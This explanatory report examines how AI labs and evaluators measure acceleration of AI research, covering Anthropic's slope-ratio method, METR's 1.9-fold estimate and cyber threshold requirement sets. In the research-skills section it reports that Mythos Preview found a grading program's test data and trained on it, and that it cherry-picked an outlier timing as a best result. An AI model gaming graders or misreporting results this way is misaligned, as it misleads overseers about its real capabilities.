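### When a threshold needs several skills

A dangerous attack usually takes more than one skill. Irregular's *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results* describes each threat using requirement sets, which are combinations of minimum skill levels that would be enough to carry it out. A model poses the threat if it meets every minimum in at least one set.

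Suppose that an attack on a company network could succeed in either of two ways:

- with new flaws, which requires at least 60 in finding, 60 in exploiting and 50 in operating inside a network
- with flaws that are already public, which requires at least 80 in exploiting and 50 in operating inside a network

The table shows an invented older model and three possible successors.

| Model | Finding | Exploiting | Operating in a network | Average | Meets a set |
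|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 70 | 30 | 50 | 50 | No |
| Successor A | 100 | 30 | 50 | 60 | No |
| Successor B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 | Yes, with new flaws |
| Successor C | 40 | 80 | 50 | 57 | Yes, with public flaws |

Successors A and B have the same average, but only B can carry out the attack. A's 30-point gain in finding flaws doesn't enable the attack because A still can't exploit the flaws it finds. C can carry out the attack, even though its average is lower than A's and it is worse at finding flaws than the older model.

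Mythos Preview may resemble successor B. A month before announcing it, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. If exploiting flaws was the weakest skill, a large improvement in it could make complete attacks possible even if the model got no better at finding flaws. Similarly, a model can reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws or by devising new kinds of attack.

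Tests of complete attacks show whether a model can combine the skills, but a failure doesn't show which skill was missing. The earlier version of Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, an exercise about industrial control systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing sections. Its ability to attack the industrial systems remained unknown. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a newer benchmark, therefore has a separate set of tasks that begin after the model has gained access to a network.

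AISI's exercises had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so completing them doesn't show that a model could attack the well-defended systems that OpenAI's threshold describes.

The token limit can also determine whether a model reaches a required success rate. Irregular defines a model's level in a skill as the difficulty at which its success rate falls to a chosen value, such as 10%. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. At that difficulty, the model would miss a 10% threshold with the smaller limit and exceed it with the larger one.

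## Anthropic's faster score growth and its threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research depends more on how fast the company's models are improving, and why, than on what a model can do. It requires the rate of progress to double, plausibly because AI is automating the research rather than because computing power or other inputs are growing faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the version in force since July 2026 compares progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and that Anthropic can meet the threshold if it either observes or expects the doubling.

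Scores on Anthropic's version of ECI have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Concluding from this that AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress requires three inferences. The first is that the models' abilities, and not just their scores, are growing faster. The second is that the models have become better at research in particular, which an index of many benchmarks doesn't show. The third is that AI caused the speed-up, which could also have come from hiring more people, running more experiments or having a good idea.

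Because of the word "plausibly", the last inference doesn't require Anthropic to prove that AI is the cause. If the evidence can't distinguish AI from the other explanations, AI is still a plausible one, so uncertainty about the cause should count towards meeting the threshold.

### The slope ratio

Anthropic introduced AECI, its version of the index, in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a developer's report on a new model's tests and risks. AECI uses Epoch's formula but covers hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch's.

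To measure acceleration, Anthropic plots its models' scores against their dates. It uses each model's best-scoring configuration and ignores any model that doesn't beat all its predecessors. It then chooses one model as a breakpoint, fits a straight line to the scores on each side and calculates

slope ratio = late slope / early slope

A ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint as before it.

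The ratio can depend heavily on the breakpoint. Suppose the index rises by a steady 15 points per year until the newest model, which scores 6 points above that trend. For simplicity, assume the late line runs straight from the breakpoint to the newest model.

| Breakpoint | Gain since then | Late slope per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months before the newest model | 2.5 + 6 = 8.5 | 51 | 3.4 |
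| 6 months before | 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 | 27 | 1.8 |
| 12 months before | 15 + 6 = 21 | 21 | 1.4 |

The same scores give a ratio of 3.4 or 1.4, although the only change was a single jump of 6 points. Only later models can show whether the faster pace will last. If they keep improving by 15 points per year from the new level, the ratio will fall towards 1.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3. A summary of the method titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the slopes, in AECI points per year:

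| Breakpoint | Early slope | Late slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The early slopes are nearly the same, so almost all the variation in the ratios comes from the late slopes. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, the late line covers only two models, so a small error in either score changes its slope a lot. The other two ratios are more believable. The ratio was slightly higher for the Sonnet 4.5 breakpoint than for the later Opus 4.5 one, whereas a single jump at Mythos Preview should have made it lower. Progress may therefore have quickened before Mythos Preview, though there are too few models to be sure.

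Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because a different reasonable selection could emphasise or play down Mythos Preview's strengths. Most of the benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score has a wide margin of error. The ratio stayed fairly stable when Anthropic removed families of benchmarks or groups of models, which is some reassurance but doesn't rule out a bias that most of the benchmarks share. Using each model's best configuration could also exaggerate the trend if newer models have settings that let them compute for longer.

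### Why Anthropic credited its researchers

Anthropic accepted in April that its models were improving faster, but it concluded that AI had not doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence came from interviews in which the people behind the advances it could identify said they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic admits that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive.

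Anthropic also argued that Mythos Preview could not have caused the acceleration that produced it. This is a good reason to rule out that model as the cause, but earlier models could still have sped up the company's research.

In the first weeks of internal use, some employees claimed that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than people had thought or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes a selection bias, because it looked mainly into positive claims and so would have missed contributions that nobody noticed.

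Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, who reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company estimated that this would less than double overall progress, and that doubling progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the earlier trend

In the Claude Opus 4.7 system card, Anthropic tested the trend again by fitting a line to the eight models that had led its index up to Opus 4.6. The line rose about 13.6 points per year. Opus 4.7 scored about 1.0 point above it, which is within the margin of error and equals less than one month of progress at that rate. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress.

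This looks like a return to the old pace, but Opus 4.7 is in a smaller size class than Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview was ahead mainly because of its size, the smaller Opus models should stay near their old trend, and the jump would be little evidence of faster research. However, Anthropic's researchers may have finished much of the work on Opus 4.7 before they could use Mythos Preview, so Opus 4.7's score is weak evidence about how much Mythos Preview helped them.

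Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio, because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and the method ignores such models. That rule is reasonable for tracking the company's best model, but it excludes evidence that could help distinguish a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace.

### METR's assessment

The most thorough outside study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the access METR had. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They didn't try out any unreleased models themselves.

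METR estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices in the analysis such as the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Across METR's alternative analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

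Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They based this on the index and other evidence, and said it wouldn't surprise them if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain.

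METR's data included Anthropic's unreleased internal models, which make a one-off jump in scores less likely. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview, with the same growth rate before and after it, but the internal models' scores kept rising too fast to fit that pattern.

However, the jump and the change of pace could both be real. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had a Claude model redraw METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matched the data quite well. The exercise was informal and used only a handful of points, but it shows how a tester could accept that progress has accelerated and still put the lasting acceleration well below a factor of 2.

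Readers can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, out of concern that the details could help other developers progress faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and important intermediate measurements. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

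### Catching up with other companies

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations for this gap. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's progress since then look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was comparatively slow, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). A slow baseline makes any later rate look faster. The threshold partly avoids this problem because it requires a comparison with the fastest sustained earlier rate.

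In a comment on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of posts begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist develops this into a rival explanation. Nostalgebraist points out that Epoch's public index grew faster after reasoning models arrived in 2024 because OpenAI's models sped up. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Nobody credited AI assistance for OpenAI's speed-up, and nostalgebraist asks why Anthropic's couldn't also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning, a year later.

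This explanation fits the size of the speed-up and needs no new cause. It is also consistent with METR's view that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025. There is less support for the claim that those factors still explain the pace a year later, since AI assistance could have become important in the meantime. A line with one bend could result from either a single lasting cause or an early cause that gave way to another.

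Measurements from different stages of training could help show where the faster growth came from. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) reports the trend in Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. If AECI growth doubled while loss kept falling at its old pace, the gain would probably have come from the later stage. But this comparison wouldn't show whether people or AI did the research behind the gain, since either could have done it in either stage.

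### Computing power, people or AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. The important word is "faster", because growth at the old rate would only have continued the old trend. Cotra describes capabilities as the product of training compute and software improvements that make better use of it. The growth rates of a product's parts add up:

rate of progress = growth in training compute + growth in software efficiency

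Suppose software and training compute each contributed 1 unit of progress per year before, for a total of 2. If the total is now 4 and training compute still contributes 1, software must contribute 3, so software progress has tripled while overall progress has doubled. If software had originally contributed two thirds of the total, software progress would have needed to become 2.5 times as fast to produce the same doubling.

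Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their labour and the compute for experiments matter equally, software progress depends on the square root of each. With the same compute, tripling software progress would then take nine times as much labour, and doubling it four times. Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner. In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

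Cotra calculated that a 12-fold gain would be enough to double progress, but Anthropic's April estimate implied that about 40-fold was necessary. The two calculations differ in how strongly they assume progress depends on researchers' labour, which no benchmark measures. METR gave the polls little weight because people had voted with emoji reactions and little deliberation.

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress has gone from 1 unit per year to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the extra unit, and the pace without it would be 1.2. METR says it lacks decisive evidence for this figure, and Anthropic employees disagreed about AI's share. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

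Ruling out faster growth in training compute doesn't rule out faster growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50% in his calculations. He uses the model

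software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

Suppose AI quadruples researchers' effective labour and Anthropic also quadruples their compute. Software progress becomes four times as fast, a gain of 3 units over the original rate of 1. More labour alone would have added about 1.1 units and more compute alone about 0.9. The remaining unit comes from increasing both together, so there is no single correct way to divide the total gain between labour and compute.

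AI's share also depends on whether indirect effects count. If Anthropic bought extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI was indirectly responsible for that compute's contribution too. Tadepalli's argument is a good reason to doubt the 80% figure, but a share somewhat below half could still be a substantial part of a doubling.

AI could also speed up research without making the index rise faster. Anthropic argued in April that if general capabilities weren't accelerating, AI-driven acceleration was very unlikely. That holds only if the other inputs keep growing at the same pace. If growth in training compute slowed just as AI began to help, the two effects could cancel out and leave the index's slope unchanged.

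### Evidence about research skills

AECI covers many kinds of tasks, so Anthropic also tested research skills more directly. The Mythos Preview system card compares three models on a set of AI research tasks, and four of the results are below. For the first three tasks, Anthropic also set a score it considers equivalent to 40 hours of human work.

| Task | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | 40-hour level |
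|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of a low-level program | 252× | 190× | 399× | 300× |
| Forecasting error (lower is better) | 5.71 | 5.80 | 4.55 | Below 5.3 |
| Complex compiler tests passed | 69% | 66% | 77% | 90% |
| Speed-up of language model training | 17× | 34× | 52× | |

Mythos Preview was the best of the three on every task, which is evidence that it improved at the kind of engineering AI research needs. But on the first task, Opus 4.6 had reached 427× with experimental software around the model, more than Mythos Preview reached with the standard software, so better software had raised the score more than the new model did. Anthropic also excluded some attempts for cheating. In one, Mythos Preview found the grading program's test data and trained its forecasting model on that data.

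Anthropic designed these tests to rule out dangerous research ability, reasoning that a model that fails them can't speed up research much. Recent models pass almost all of them, so the tests can no longer rule out that ability. But passing doesn't show that a model can choose a worthwhile question or judge an ambiguous result.

Examples from everyday use were less favourable. After optimising a program, Mythos Preview ran about 160 more experiments, most of them repeats of identical code, to try to get a faster time by chance. It noted that the typical time was about 7.58 microseconds but recorded an outlier of 7.473 as a new best. This would be poor judgement in a human researcher, however good the code. Anthropic chose such examples to illustrate weaknesses, so they don't show how common the problem is.

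In an outside test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five main insights from an unpublished machine learning project, compared with two for Opus 4.6. This test is closer to actual research than most benchmarks are, but the two models differ by only two insights on one task.

Anthropic also asked 18 employees whether Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. One thought it already could, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. This is weak evidence. Anthropic partly acknowledges this, saying it suspects the numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the participants. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised a similar survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR (2026) also reports, in its own survey of AI use, that people find it hard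 to answer complex quantitative questions accurately. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubted the fourfold productivity figure. Its *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses, with low confidence, that AI had sped up the labour of Anthropic's staff by a factor of about 1.55.

Counts of code don't depend on anyone's impression. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents at least doubled the average researcher's output. His calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, which is doubtful because AI models can easily write more lines than a task needs. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

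This evidence points more to a large gain in programming and running experiments than to a gain in research judgement. METR also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though employees described early signs of this. In April, Anthropic thought a model was unlikely to speed up progress dramatically unless it could replace many senior researchers or had extreme specialised skills. METR's findings suggest that this was too confident. If METR is right about AI's share, models can roughly double a company's pace by helping people try more ideas, even if the models are much worse than those people at choosing which ideas to try.

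### Observed and expected progress

In August 2026, Anthropic said in the public version of a risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was a speedup of just under 2x, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered a speedup above 2x plausible.

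METR saw the private version and calculated from one of its main indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, so "not yet by a factor of 2" implied more precision than the evidence allowed.

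In early November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might be about to meet the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had done so. The company said it based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Cotra had concluded a few days earlier, from METR's report and the text of the policy, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. This may be right, but the index can't confirm it, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, which is from well below the required doubling to well above it. The policy doesn't require confirmation, however. A company has to act if it expects its next models to double the old pace and AI is a plausible reason, even if the doubling can't yet be confirmed from the scores.
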